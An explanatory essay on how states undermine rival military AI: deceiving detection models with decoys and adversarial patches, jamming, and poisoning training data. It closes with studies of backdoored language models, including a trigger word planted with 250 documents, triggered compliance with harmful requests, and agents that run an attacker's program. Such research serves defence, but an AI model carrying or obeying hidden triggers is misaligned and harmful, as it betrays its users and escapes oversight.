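# How states undermine each other's military AI, and what that does to sharing technical information

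## What it means to undermine a rival's AI

Armed forces use artificial intelligence to search imagery for targets, compare options and plan operations. When an army relies on this software, its rivals have a reason to make the software fail. They can fool it, tamper with the data it learns from, knock out the computers that run it, steal it, or cut off something it needs. Military writers call these operations counter-AI. It is easiest to see what a rival could attack by looking at a working system, and the American Maven Smart System has an unusually full public record.

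Maven is a decision-support system, software that analyses data and recommends assessments, targets or actions to commanders. The Pentagon founded the parent programme, Project Maven, in 2017, and the data company Palantir is its main industry partner. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* (2026), an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, the United States used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its 2026 war with Iran. China is working on similar tools. Foreign Policy (2022) reported that both militaries were developing AI to recognise targets and control fire.

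### From satellite image to strike

The chain begins with optical and radar images, which the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps gets from government and commercial satellites. Christopher Chabrier-Montijo, a targeting officer in the corps, described the process in the Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment* (2023). Some companies also do the first analysis themselves. The satellite firm Maxar won a contract to photograph sites around the world, run detection models on the images and deliver the results to the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency within hours, according to Taylor's *AI-powered object detection technology to be provided to NGA by Maxar* (2025). The military also uses data from other sources besides satellite images. US Central Command's version of Maven drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to CSIS. All of this depends on working sensors,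 links that carry their output, and the scene in front of the camera being what it appears to be.

A model must be trained to recognize a missile launcher before it can find one. People label launchers, guns, radars and ships in a large set of images, and a training program adjusts the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves, until its answers match the labels. Training takes compute, which means chips, data centres and power. The model does worse on whatever the images leave out. *Maven, a system that analyzes satellite data to identify targets*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives test results from around 2024 in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, against 84 percent for human analysts. Deserts were overrepresented in the training images, and Maven's success rate fell in other settings. The system has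 improved since then.

Training also continues after the army has received the system. Analysts accept or reject the model's detections, and developers use those decisions to improve the next version. In an exercise in June 2023, the corps injected thousands of detections to stress its analysts, and government laboratories captured the results for future models. A dummy launcher convincing enough to fool an analyst could therefore, in principle, enter the training data as a correct detection.

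Inference is the use of a trained model on new inputs. For example, a vision model processes a satellite image, and the whole staff can see the detections on a shared map, where a yellow box marks each possible target. Inference also needs compute and a network that reaches the headquarters, and it works best when new images resemble the old ones. Soldiers interviewed for *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), had noticed the algorithm getting worse as the weather shifted, so they went back to the developers, who adjusted it. At least 21 private companies helped build the system, so this kind of repair depends on people outside the army.

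An artillery intelligence officer and the image analysts then decide which detections to keep, checking them against a target list and selection standards that the commander has already approved. The software ranks the remaining targets and sends them to the artillery's fire-control system, or over a data link to aircraft. In January 2023 the corps ran the whole process on training equipment in North Carolina and Nevada. At Nellis Air Force Base, an artillery brigade fired live rounds, and at Fort Liberty, a B-52 bomber dropped live ordnance.

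Probasco found that about 20 people using Maven could match a targeting cell of more than 2,000 from the 2003 Iraq war. A headquarters that has cut its staff to 20 cannot quickly go back to the old method if the software fails, so the size of the cut is also a rough measure of its exposure. Human review has limits too. Analysts can reject a false detection, but when the model misses a launcher, no yellow box prompts them to look there. IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo, warns that such tools can lead to misidentified targets even where a human formally stays in control.

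### Where undermining begins and ends

Undermining is a deliberate act by one state that makes a rival's AI less capable or reduces the rival's justified confidence in it. The definition includes confidence because an attack can succeed without changing the model. If an army finds that an intruder had access to its training images for a month and cannot establish what the intruder changed, its commanders lose their grounds for trusting the model, even if it works perfectly. They may have to switch it off or check all its output by hand. Unsupported claims that a rival's software is bad would not count, because they give the rival no reason to doubt it.

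Undermining is deliberate, unlike an accident, but the two can look alike. On 28 February 2026, a strike on a primary school in Minab, Iran, killed more than 170 people, mostly students, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026). Forecast International's *AI in Iran* (2026), relaying the New York Times, reports that a preliminary Pentagon investigation found the United States responsible and pointed to old intelligence that still listed the building as part of the military base next door. A fence had been built between them some time from 2013 to 2016. That account mentions no adversary, but an enemy who had planted a false record in a target database could have caused the same strike, and the operators might have been unable to tell the difference.

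A rival could attack any dependency in the Maven chain, because a failure at any link can stop the right target from reaching the commander, or send the wrong one. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, lists theft of model weights, poisoned training data, blinded or spoofed sensors, disabled data relays and physical damage to hardware. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Data Is the Target* (2026) adds undersea cables, and argues that data deserves particular attention because the more of it a decision-support system takes in, the more useful and exposed the system becomes. CSET's *Beyond Targeting* (2026) supports this indirectly. It studied how such software might plan ammunition resupply and daily air missions, and found that the main obstacle was getting access to the necessary data, which was harder than writing the software. Data that is hard for the owner to assemble is presumably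 also hard to replace or check after an attack.

Undermining a rival's AI differs from racing to build better AI, though a state can do both. C4ISRNET's *US must develop measures to counter Chinese artificial intelligence* (2025), an opinion article, treats staying ahead of China and weakening China's systems as separate tasks that need separate doctrine. Undermining may be the higher priority for a middle power such as Australia. An essay in The Forge, an Australian defence publication, argues that Australia's future lies in breaking its adversaries' AI and that building the best or the most AI matters less.

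The attraction of that idea rests on the belief that attacking an AI system is easier than building one. Saltini (2024), in *Navigating cyber vulnerabilities in AI-enabled military systems*, judges that an attack often takes less expertise and fewer resources than designing and training the system, but gives no measurements. Attacks that are easy in a laboratory may also be harder in war. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) notes that most published attacks on models rely on gradients, which are calculations of how small changes to an input shift the model's output, and that real attackers may not work this way. DARPA's *SABER*, a programme description from the Pentagon's research agency, states that researchers have tested such attacks mostly under unusually clean conditions, that nobody has practically demonstrated them in operational settings,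 and that the risk to battlefield systems therefore remains largely unknown.

Using AI to attack other things is also different from undermining a rival's AI. *Graph of Effort* (2025) divides "offensive AI" into attacks that use AI as a tool and attacks on AI models. An AI program that writes malware to shut down a power station is in the first group. But the same malware undermines a rival's AI if the attacker chose that power station because it supplies the data centre where the rival trains its targeting models. Whether an attack undermines a rival's AI therefore depends on its target, whatever tool the attacker uses.

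Ordinary espionage doesn't change the rival's system. A spy who learns that a detection model covers radars but not decoys helps his own side plan, but the model works as well as before. Espionage is hard to separate from undermining, though, because an attacker often needs knowledge of a model to fool it.

### Four hard cases

Dummy tanks are much older than AI. Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* (2025) opens with a Chinese exercise at Zhurihe in the Gobi Desert, where one side shelled the other's artillery, watched plumes rise from the apparently destroyed batteries, and then learned that it had fired into a trap. A decoy undermines AI, rather than only deceiving an enemy who happens to own some, if the side that places it expects a model to examine the image and intends the model to get it wrong. An outside observer can rarely check that intention,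 but the alternative is to exclude the cheapest way of fooling a detection model merely because it also fools people.

The Cipher Brief's *Counter-AI May Be the Most Important AI Battlefront* describes a purer, hypothetical case, in which a pattern that people would not notice makes a drone's software classify a vehicle as civilian infrastructure. This requires no hacking. The pattern and a dummy tank also call for different defences. Having a person check the target helps against the pattern, because the person will still see a vehicle, but a good dummy tank may fool the person too.

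An export ban on advanced chips makes a rival's future AI systems slower or more expensive to train and run than they would otherwise have been, but does not affect its existing ones. If a government imposes the ban to hold back a rival's military AI, the ban is undermining by denial, even though it is public and operates through the government's own companies. A ban meant only to protect a domestic industry is not undermining, even if it also slows the rival's military AI. Export bans and sabotage differ greatly in law and in the danger of escalation, but both reduce the compute behind the rival's models.

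Copying a model through its public interface is harder to classify. The copier sends the model many questions, records the answers and trains a second model on them, a technique called distillation. This leaves the original model unharmed. If the copier only wants a good model of its own, the theft is a way of catching up and belongs with racing and espionage. But a copy also lets an attacker rehearse attacks on the original. Saltini points out that greater knowledge of a model is likely to reveal further exploits, possibly including ways to fool detection. When a state copies a rival's targeting model to search for blind spots, the theft counts as undermining because it reduces the confidence the rival can justifiably place in the original, even if the rival never learns of the copy.

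Maven also illustrates the last case, in which a supplier withdraws service. Google left the project in 2018 after its employees protested. In 2026 the government broke with a supplier instead. Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, had powered Maven's language functions. According to CSIS, Anthropic refused to allow "any lawful use" of Claude or to drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply chain risk, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, admitted that the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor" and could not easily switch on another model inside classified networks.

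Neither episode counts as undermining, because no rival state acted, but both show how much a rival might gain if it could produce the same result. A government would meet the definition if it ordered a company under its control to cut off another country's military to weaken that military's AI.

### Forms of undermining

Computer security specialists usually sort attacks by what they damage: confidentiality (who can see the system's secrets), integrity (whether its output is right) and availability (whether it works at all). *Securing AI Systems* (2025) maps attacks on AI to these properties and to the components they hit, and Saltini applies the same scheme to military examples. It helps to split the list further for a contest between states, because fooling a finished model and corrupting one in training both damage integrity, but an attacker must do them at different times and with different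 access.

| Effect | Main target | Example | Time of action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deceive | Sensors, or the model during inference | A pattern that makes a launcher look like something harmless to the model | Mostly during conflict, after preparation in peacetime |
| Corrupt | Training data, labels or weights | False labels slipped into a set of training images | Mostly before conflict, with the harm appearing later |
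| Disable | Data centres, power, networks, drones | Jamming a data link or striking a data centre | Mostly during conflict; covert sabotage can come earlier |
| Steal | Weights, training data, design details | Copying a model and searching it for weaknesses | Mostly before conflict |
| Deny | Chips, commercial imagery, software services | An export ban, or an order to a supplier to end service | Before or during conflict |

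Much of what the table lists happens before any shooting starts. The Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon*, an article from the law-of-war centre at West Point, recommends that the United States corrupt the training data of adversaries' reconnaissance and targeting systems, and says it can do so in peacetime. It compares this to the clandestine access and surveillance that special forces use to prepare an area before an operation. A state that followed this advice would be tampering with a rival's systems while the two were still trading and negotiating.

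### Interference and accidents

In *AI Safety, Security, and Stability Among Great Powers* (2019), Andrew Imbrie and Elsa Kania observed that adversaries can deliberately interfere with AI systems by corrupting data, launching cyberattacks and manipulating brittle algorithms. They were equally worried about accidental failures. Militaries might rush untested systems into service to gain an edge, and those systems might then interact in ways that escalate a crisis nobody wanted. Rivals therefore share an interest in preventing accidental failures in each other's AI, but helping a rival make its systems safer may also help it field better weapons sooner. Rivals also have little trust in each other. CSET's *Great powers must talk to each other about AI* (2020) notes that militaries tend to judge one another by worst-case possibilities, but it still recommends adding AI safety to existing talks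 on cyber security and nuclear issues.

Homeland Security News Wire reports that the US military recently came close to boarding a Chinese commercial ship after an AI system, drawing on intercepted signals and open sources, led analysts to believe that the ship was carrying nuclear components to Iran. China has a military interest in American systems making mistakes, but because the ship was Chinese, it would also have had to decide how to respond to the boarding.

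## Deceiving AI systems in the field

An army can mislead a rival's trained model without entering its network, by changing the scene in front of the sensors or the signals that reach them. The model processes the false evidence as it would any other input. Its weights stay the same, so an engineer who inspects the software finds nothing wrong. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls these attacks evasion and lists them separately from data poisoning, which corrupts a model's training data.

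The deceiver may want the model to miss a real launcher (a false negative) or to accept a fake one (a false positive). Researchers have mostly tested false negatives, though armies have long experience with both kinds of deception.

### Decoys and altered signatures

An object's signature is the pattern a sensor records from it, such as its outline in a photograph, its heat in an infrared image or its echo on radar. A detection model scores how closely that pattern matches the examples it learned from, so a decoy only has to reproduce what the sensor records. A painted plywood launcher may be enough for a camera, but it needs a heater and some metal to pass on infrared and radar as well.

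Armies can also give a real vehicle a false signature. According to Defense One, Chinese forces practise this with coatings and emitters that imitate another vehicle's radar, heat and visual profile and its engine vibration. Chinese companies sell such equipment. Huaqin Technology markets camouflage that covers radar, infrared and visible light together, and JX Gauss advertises a full-size inflatable radar vehicle with remote-controlled moving parts.

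In the exercise at Zhurihe, the Red commander set out dummy guns and what he called "professional stand-ins", which imitated the signatures of units and troops. Blue's sensors and AI-assisted targeting identified these decoys as real. Blue's artillery fired on them, which wasted ammunition and revealed where its own guns were. When Blue began to move the guns to avoid return fire, the controllers stopped the exercise and announced that Blue had already lost more than half of its fire units.

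The War Zone's *China's Largest Base Has Replicas Of Taiwan's Presidential Building, Eiffel Tower* explains that Blue is the enemy in Chinese exercises, the reverse of Western usage. Tearline's *Infrastructure Developments for Training China's Army* identifies Zhurihe's permanent Blue force as the 195th Mechanized Infantry Brigade. If that brigade played Blue here, the decoys fooled soldiers who train on this ground all year. But the story rests on Chinese accounts, chiefly the winning commander's explanation. Defense One does not report how many decoys were used, describe Blue's software, or indicate whether human analysts alone would have done better.

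Chinese units also prepare for enemy deception. In August 2023 an air force drone regiment added real and fake targets to its drills, so that pilots had to tell them apart. A 2024 Chinese study proposed a way for unmanned underwater vehicles to recognise and ignore acoustic decoys while attacking a ship.

The war in Ukraine has produced cases with more outside reporting, though in none of them is it clear that an AI system was deceived. The Washington Post reported in August 2022 that Ukraine had built wooden copies of the American HIMARS rocket launcher, which had drawn at least ten Russian Kalibr cruise missiles, according to a Ukrainian official. Russian drones spotted the copies and passed their locations to ships in the Black Sea. The report gives no sign that a detection model was involved, so the copies may have fooled only people.

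Russian crews laid car tyres across the wings of parked bombers. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in September 2024 that tyres on the wings make it hard for many computer vision models to recognise an aircraft. Her remark does not establish that tyres ever saved a bomber, but the method costs almost nothing and requires no knowledge of the model.

### Why a small change can be enough

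An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a model misclassify it. The alteration can be too slight for a person to notice. An image can be represented as a point in a space with one coordinate for each pixel value. The model divides this space into regions, one for each label, and the surface between two regions is a decision boundary. The attacker looks for the smallest change that moves the image across a boundary and so changes its label.

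The basic formula comes from the fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy published in 2014:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the original image, y is its correct label and θ is the model's weights. J is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The gradient ∇ₓJ gives the direction in which a small change to each pixel value would increase the loss. The sign function keeps only that direction, as +1 or −1, and ε sets how far each value moves.

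The attacker changes each pixel value only slightly, but the effects add up across the image. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 values. Suppose, for illustration, that each value runs from 0 to 1 and that a model's score for "launcher" is a weighted sum of them, with every weight either 0.01 or −0.01. If the attacker moves every value by 0.03 in whichever direction lowers the score, the score falls by 0.03 × 0.01 × 3,072, or about 0.92. An image that scored 0.5 above the boundary would then be about 0.42 below it. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel each other out and typically shift the score by about 0.02. Real networks are more complex than a weighted sum, but they respond to small changes similarly enough for the method to work.

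In the field, however, an enemy could adjust every pixel only from inside the network that connects the sensor to the model. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* notes that, with such access, ordinary cyberattacks on an AI system are often more practical than mathematical ones. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), written for the US Air Force, accordingly treats strong cyber defence as the first line of protection against many, and probably most, adversarial attacks.

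An attacker outside the network has to put something in the scene, usually an adversarial patch. This is a printed pattern that covers a small part of the image but can change that part by any amount. The designer does not know which image the camera will capture, so he optimises the pattern over many images, varying its size, angle and lighting.

### Tests with printed patches

The RAND Corporation tested such patches outdoors. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues reported that many attacks meant to hide objects were infeasible in military operations. They drove a Jeep through high desert and dense foliage while a drone filmed it from up to 400 feet (about 120 metres). They fixed patches to the Jeep, laid others along its route, and ran three detection models on the footage. The test gave the attacker every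 advantage, including complete knowledge of the models.

When the team digitally pasted the patches into images, detection fell almost to zero. The printed patches disrupted the models only at low altitude, because above roughly 100 feet (30 metres) the Jeep appeared too small for the camera to resolve the pattern.

Most of RAND's case follows from that problem of scale. A surveillance aircraft may fly at 25,000 feet, and the team estimated that a patch would have to be at least the size of a football field to work from that height, which is too big for anything that moves. The attacker also has no control over the camera's angle or zoom. Video gives the defender many chances to find the vehicle, because at 30 frames a second, a patch that worked 99 percent of the time would still fail about once every 3.3 seconds. That figure assumes that errors in different frames are independent. Neighbouring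 frames are nearly identical, so a patch that works in one will probably work in the next, and the gaps between detections could be much longer.

Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, report outdoor results from greater heights, for three cars filmed from about 40 metres in a side street and about 60 metres over a car park. The roof patch measured roughly 1.2 by 0.8 metres, and its designers had full access to the detector, an older model called YOLOv3. The patch cut the detector's confidence that an object was present to between 20 and 34 percent of normal at 40 metres, and to between 21 and 75 percent at 60 metres. Strips laid on the ground around the car lowered confidence most in the digital tests but did worse outdoors, possibly because of small placement errors and changes in viewpoint.

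It is unclear how much of this is new. Woo and Lee credit their table of outdoor results to a paper that Du and colleagues presented in January 2022, so the measurements may be older than RAND's report. The table also shows only how far the detector's confidence fell. If its confidence score for a car drops to a quarter of the usual level, the detector misses the car only if that score is below its threshold.

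A patch may also work just by covering part of the car. In Woo and Lee's digital tests, the optimised roof patch cut average precision, a combined measure of finding and locating vehicles, from 56 percent to 6 percent. A random pattern cut it to 20 percent, so over 70 percent of the drop required no adversarial design.

Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, used an ordinary decal of the same size as a control for every result. They measured the colours one printer could produce and kept their designs within that range. In simulation, with the camera almost directly overhead, their decal's success rate against one model that labels images pixel by pixel fell from 69 percent at 19 to 30 metres to 4 percent at 50 to 63 metres. It never worked at steep side angles. Against four object detectors, the adversarial design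 never beat the ordinary decal by more than 2.6 percentage points.

Shrestha and colleagues then printed the decal, stuck it on two die-cast model vehicles, and photographed each pose with and without it. In 21 of the 24 pairs, the camera's scaled-up altitude fell within the simulated range, and the decal failed in all 21. At the 5 percent level, 21 straight failures rule out only success rates above 13.3 percent, and the simulation had predicted 12.1 percent. They therefore cannot tell whether the decal failed to transfer to the real world or would have succeeded occasionally in a longer test, and they make no claim about full-size vehicles outdoors.

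Another of their experiments helps explain why digital demonstrations look so much better. When the team designed a separate printable decal for each of 24 simulated images, all 24 attacks succeeded. A single decal designed for every vehicle, altitude and position succeeded in 42 percent of the same images. An army can't tailor a decal to each image, because it has to print its decals before it knows what the enemy's camera will record.

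These later results don't change RAND's conclusion for aircraft at high altitude, but they weaken it for small drones, which often fly low enough for a pattern on a roof to fill enough of the image to have an effect. If the outdoor figures in Woo and Lee are reliable, a patch could make a cheap drone less reliable at 40 metres, at least when the attacker has a copy of the drone's model.

### Jamming, false signals and cheaper tricks

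RAND also objected to the cost of adversarial attacks. Zhang and colleagues compared an advanced adversarial attack with crude methods on software that identifies speakers in recordings of Mandarin. The software was right 82 percent of the time on clean audio. The adversarial attack, which adds carefully computed, nearly inaudible noise, cut this to 70 percent. Ordinary static cut it to 56 percent, and lowering the recording's sampling rate cut it to 32 percent. Lowering the sampling rate by just 10 percent, which a listener would not notice, significantly reduced accuracy.

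The comparison is a little unfair to the advanced attack, because its inventors built it to fool transcription software. But it stopped working once the team played it into a microphone and sent it by radio. The team also cited a newer attack, FAKEBOB, which had succeeded 70 to 100 percent of the time over the air, although such laboratory tests typically use a quiet room with the speaker beside the microphone. They thought audio attacks might be almost good enough for military use.

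The results for radar were similar. A corner reflector is a cheap piece of angled metal that returns a very strong echo. When the team added simulated foot-wide reflectors to the centre of military vehicles in radar images, a detection model's average precision fell from 57 percent to 32 percent. Retraining the model on images with reflectors brought its precision back up to 56 percent. The reflectors are also bright enough to draw attention to the vehicles they are supposed to hide.

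Transmitters are more flexible because some can record an incoming radar pulse and send back an altered copy, which can place noise or false objects anywhere in the resulting image. The operator must track the enemy's sensor very accurately, but a successful signal can deceive human analysts as well as software. Zhang and colleagues saw no reason for an army with such a device to limit itself to patterns that fool only a model.

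Jamming is blunter and buries the real signal in noise. According to Defense One, Chinese military writers also see a benefit in making an opponent's computers sort through the clutter, which leaves less capacity for real targets. Chengdu M&S Electronics, one of several suppliers, lists a radar decoy round and equipment that generates false target signals.

RAND's study covered only hiding and left decoys for future work, so it is not evidence against what reportedly happened at Zhurihe. If anything, the study and the reports agree, since dummy guns and false signatures are the kind of older deception that the RAND team expected to work better than adversarial patterns.

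### GARD and the testing of defences

In 2019 DARPA began a programme called Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD). Its best-known public products are testing tools. In December 2021 the agency announced a set that included Armory, a test bed that runs repeatable attacks against a proposed defence; the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library of attacks and defences that began at IBM; and APRICOT, a collection of more than 1,000 photographs of printed patches in real places.

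Such tools matter because a defence may stop the one attack its inventor tried and fail against a slightly different one. With a shared test bed, other researchers can check the inventor's claim under the same conditions. This is less than the guarantee in GARD's name. DARPA's later description of SABER calls the risk to battlefield systems largely unknown, which suggests that GARD did not settle how military models would fare against a determined enemy.

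### Combining sensors

A printed patch designed to fool a camera does not affect radar. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommended sensor fusion, which means combining evidence from different kinds of sensor before deciding what is there.

Suppose a camera system detects 90 percent of missile launchers in the open, and camouflage cuts this to 40 percent. A radar system detects 80 percent with or without camouflage. If the two systems' errors are independent, both miss a camouflaged launcher with probability 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, so an army that accepts a detection from either one finds 88 percent. Without camouflage, it would find 98 percent. Camouflage therefore lowers its detection rate by 10 percentage points, compared with 50 for an army that uses only cameras.

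Camouflage that works against several sensors at once removes much of this protection. If the same net also cut radar detection to 30 percent, the combined detection rate would be 1 − 0.6 × 0.7, or 58 percent.

Suppose the enemy now adds 40 decoys that look like uncamouflaged launchers to both systems. The camera system flags 90 percent of the decoys as launchers, and the radar system flags 80 percent. The area also contains 10 camouflaged launchers and 10,000 ordinary vehicles. The camera system wrongly flags 1 percent of the ordinary vehicles, and the radar system 2 percent. The table gives the average results, again assuming independent errors.

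| Rule for accepting a detection | Launchers found (of 10) | Decoys accepted (of 40) | Ordinary vehicles flagged (of 10,000) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Camera alone | 4.0 | 36.0 | 100 |
| Radar alone | 8.0 | 32.0 | 200 |
| Either one | 8.8 | 39.2 | 298 |
| Both must agree | 3.2 | 28.8 | 2 |

Accepting a detection from either system finds the most launchers, but it produces about 337 false alarms for fewer than nine real targets. A small targeting cell would have to check them all or start ignoring the software. Requiring both systems to agree removes nearly all the ordinary vehicles, and with no decoys about 62 percent of the remaining detections would be real. The 40 decoys cut that share to about 9 percent. They pass the stricter test more easily than the real launchers because the enemy has hidden the launchers and placed the decoys in plain view.

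A drawback of using decoys is that once the defender recognises some as fakes, it can retrain its models on images of them, as the RAND team pointed out.

The assumption that sensors err independently is also doubtful. Zhang and colleagues cite the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. It carried a camera, a radar and a laser rangefinder, and by their account two of the three failed to identify a woman walking a bicycle across the road, so a majority vote among the sensors would also have failed. The software compounded the problem by discarding an object's history whenever it reclassified the object, which happened at least six times in the last 5.6 seconds before the crash.

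The RAND team's remedy is to keep a continuous record of each object, regardless of its current label. A targeting system could also use this record to spot a launcher that has not moved for a week and may be a decoy. An inflatable decoy with remote-controlled parts would be harder to detect this way.

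## Corrupting training data and models

Unlike decoys, patches and jamming, data poisoning changes the enemy's model itself, by corrupting the data it learns from. The damage is stored in the model's weights, so it reaches every headquarters that installs the software. The attacker may have corrupted the data years before a war.

### How poisoned data changes a model

A training program repeats one small step many times. It takes a batch of examples, measures the error in the model's answers and shifts the weights to reduce that error:

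θ ← θ − η · (1/B) · Σ ∇_θ J(θ, xᵢ, yᵢ)

As before, θ is the model's weights and J is the loss. The batch contains B examples, each with an input xᵢ and a label yᵢ, and η sets the step size. The calculation is the same whether a label is true or false, so anyone who supplies some of the examples partly determines how the weights change.

The crudest way to poison training data is to mislabel it. Wrong labels scattered at random mostly make a model a little worse at everything, but wrong labels concentrated on one kind of object can make it misread that object. Suppose a training set contains 10,000 vehicles, including 40 launchers under one kind of net, and someone relabels 30 of the launchers as lorries. The model will probably learn to classify vehicles under that net as lorries. If the army tests it on images with the same mix, misreading all 40 launchers lowers its accuracy by only 0.4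 percentage points, which nobody would take for an attack.

A reviewer who opened those 30 images would see the false labels. Clean-looking poison can pass such a review because the labels are correct and the images look normal, though the attacker has chosen or slightly altered the images so that the model learns a misleading cue. A similar attack is possible with text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Bouaziz and colleagues in which a language model learned responses to particular prompts that never appeared in its training data, so a defender could not find those prompts by searching the data.

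A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present, such as a mark on a vehicle's roof or a phrase in a document. It need not lower the model's test score, because the test data do not contain the trigger. A backdoor might also make visual deception easier. An adversarial patch has to exploit weaknesses the model already has, whereas a poisoned model could learn to respond to a plain shape that prints well. Distance from the camera would still limit how well the shape works.

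### Ways into a rival's pipeline

Large language models first learn from a huge body of text, in a stage called pretraining. Most of that text comes from the public web, which anyone can add to. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate by Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5 percent of Wikipedia's tokens (words or fragments of words), which would poison about 0.27 percent of Dolma, a widely used training set. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) identifies another entry point, the discussion areas of other people's web pages. It also presents a method for estimating how much planted text remains after developers crawl and filter the web, a step that earlier studies had mostly ignored. A state that poisons the web also poisons the material its own developers use, although it knows which planted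 text to look for.

Developers often buy the smaller, more specialised datasets for later training from contractors, and a rival could infiltrate those contractors. Souly and colleagues raise this possibility but note that its feasibility is less studied. Maven's long list of suppliers suggests how many companies an intelligence service might try to infiltrate.

An army can also adopt a complete model that someone else trained. Developers of open models publish the weights, which other organisations download and adapt. The developer controlled all the training data, so it could insert a backdoor without breaking into anyone's systems. Copying a closed model by distillation, which means training a new model on its outputs, carries a similar risk, because a developer who expects unauthorised copying can corrupt those outputs.

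Insiders have the most direct access to training data and models. An analyst with a security clearance could mislabel images, and an engineer with access to the training files could replace some of them or edit the weights. An attacker with access to the hardware might alter the stored weights without changing the training data.

### The 250-document study

Earlier experiments usually assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1 percent. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that is 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the average length that Souly and colleagues used. Their team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested whether a small, fixed number of documents would be enough to corrupt a model.

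They trained language models from scratch in four sizes, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights. Each model normally received about 20 tokens of text per weight, so the largest learned from more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each model's data. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the normal amount of text, and ran each of the 24 combinations three times, for a total of 72 models.

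The trigger was the word "SUDO" in angle brackets. A poisoned document began with a piece of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. The attack succeeded if the model wrote normally without the trigger and produced gibberish after it. To measure gibberish, the team used perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) · Σ ln pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the probability of the i-th token in an output of n tokens. A perplexity of 50 means the tokens were, on average, as hard to predict as a fair draw from 50 options. The team gave each model 300 clean passages with and without the trigger, and counted the attack as a success if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

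With 100 documents the attack failed. With 250 it worked on all four model sizes, raising perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035 percent of the smallest model's data and 0.00016 percent of the largest's. Charts published by Anthropic show that by the end of training the increase was about 240 for the smallest model and 400 to 500 for the two largest. With 500 documents, the results for the four sizes were hard to tell apart. The same number of documents probably works across sizes because larger models learn more from each example, which makes up for the poisoned documents being a smaller share of their data.

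Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with other behaviours. They resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on, even when their share of the data varied from 0.1 to 5 percent. They then poisoned the data for fine-tuning, the later training that adapts a finished model to a task, so that a version of Meta's Llama would comply with harmful requests that contained the trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success.

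A backdoor that makes a model print gibberish on a trigger falls far short of controlling a targeting system. If a decision-support system began printing nonsense, its operators would notice and switch it off. Losing it mid-battle could hurt an army, but a more valuable backdoor would drop one launcher from a list and leave everything else looking right. Anthropic acknowledges that complex behaviours have proved harder to plant than gibberish, and that the pattern may not hold for models larger than 13 billion weights. The team tested only language models, so the figure of 250 may not apply to models that read satellite images.

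The trigger was also unusually easy to teach because it almost never appears in ordinary text, so hardly any clean examples contradicted the poisoned ones. If an attacker wanted a model to misread a common vehicle, the poisoned examples would compete with every correctly labelled picture of that vehicle in the training data.

Anthropic argues that attackers have more trouble getting any particular page into a developer's training data than producing enough documents, and that someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could just make it longer.

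### Whether backdoors survive later training

Before deploying a pretrained model, developers train it further on selected examples to make it useful and safe, and this might erase a backdoor. Souly and colleagues did not test the full process. When they continued training their language-switching model on clean data, the backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data. They could not explain the differences.

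In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) followed a backdoor from pretraining to the finished agent, a program that carries out tasks by running commands on a computer. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1 percent were poisoned, and then turned each model into an agent using only clean data. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run a program that the attacker controlled.

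The backdoor survived every stage of training in the largest model. One trigger, a kind of file name that the victim's own requests would naturally contain, worked on 92.7 percent of test prompts. Another, a rare string that an attacker would have to plant in something the agent reads, worked on 10.5 percent. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary tests and almost never issued the command without a trigger. A check of the raw model could have missed the backdoor, because it hardly showed until the next stage of training taught the model the format of a conversation.

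Both percentages count a prompt as a success if the agent issued the command at least once in 32 tries. The average success rate on a single try could therefore be as low as about 8 percent for the file names and 0.35 percent for the rare string. That may be enough for a thief who targets a popular coding agent, because its thousands of users give him many chances, but a commander who needs an enemy's system to fail during one raid has far fewer.

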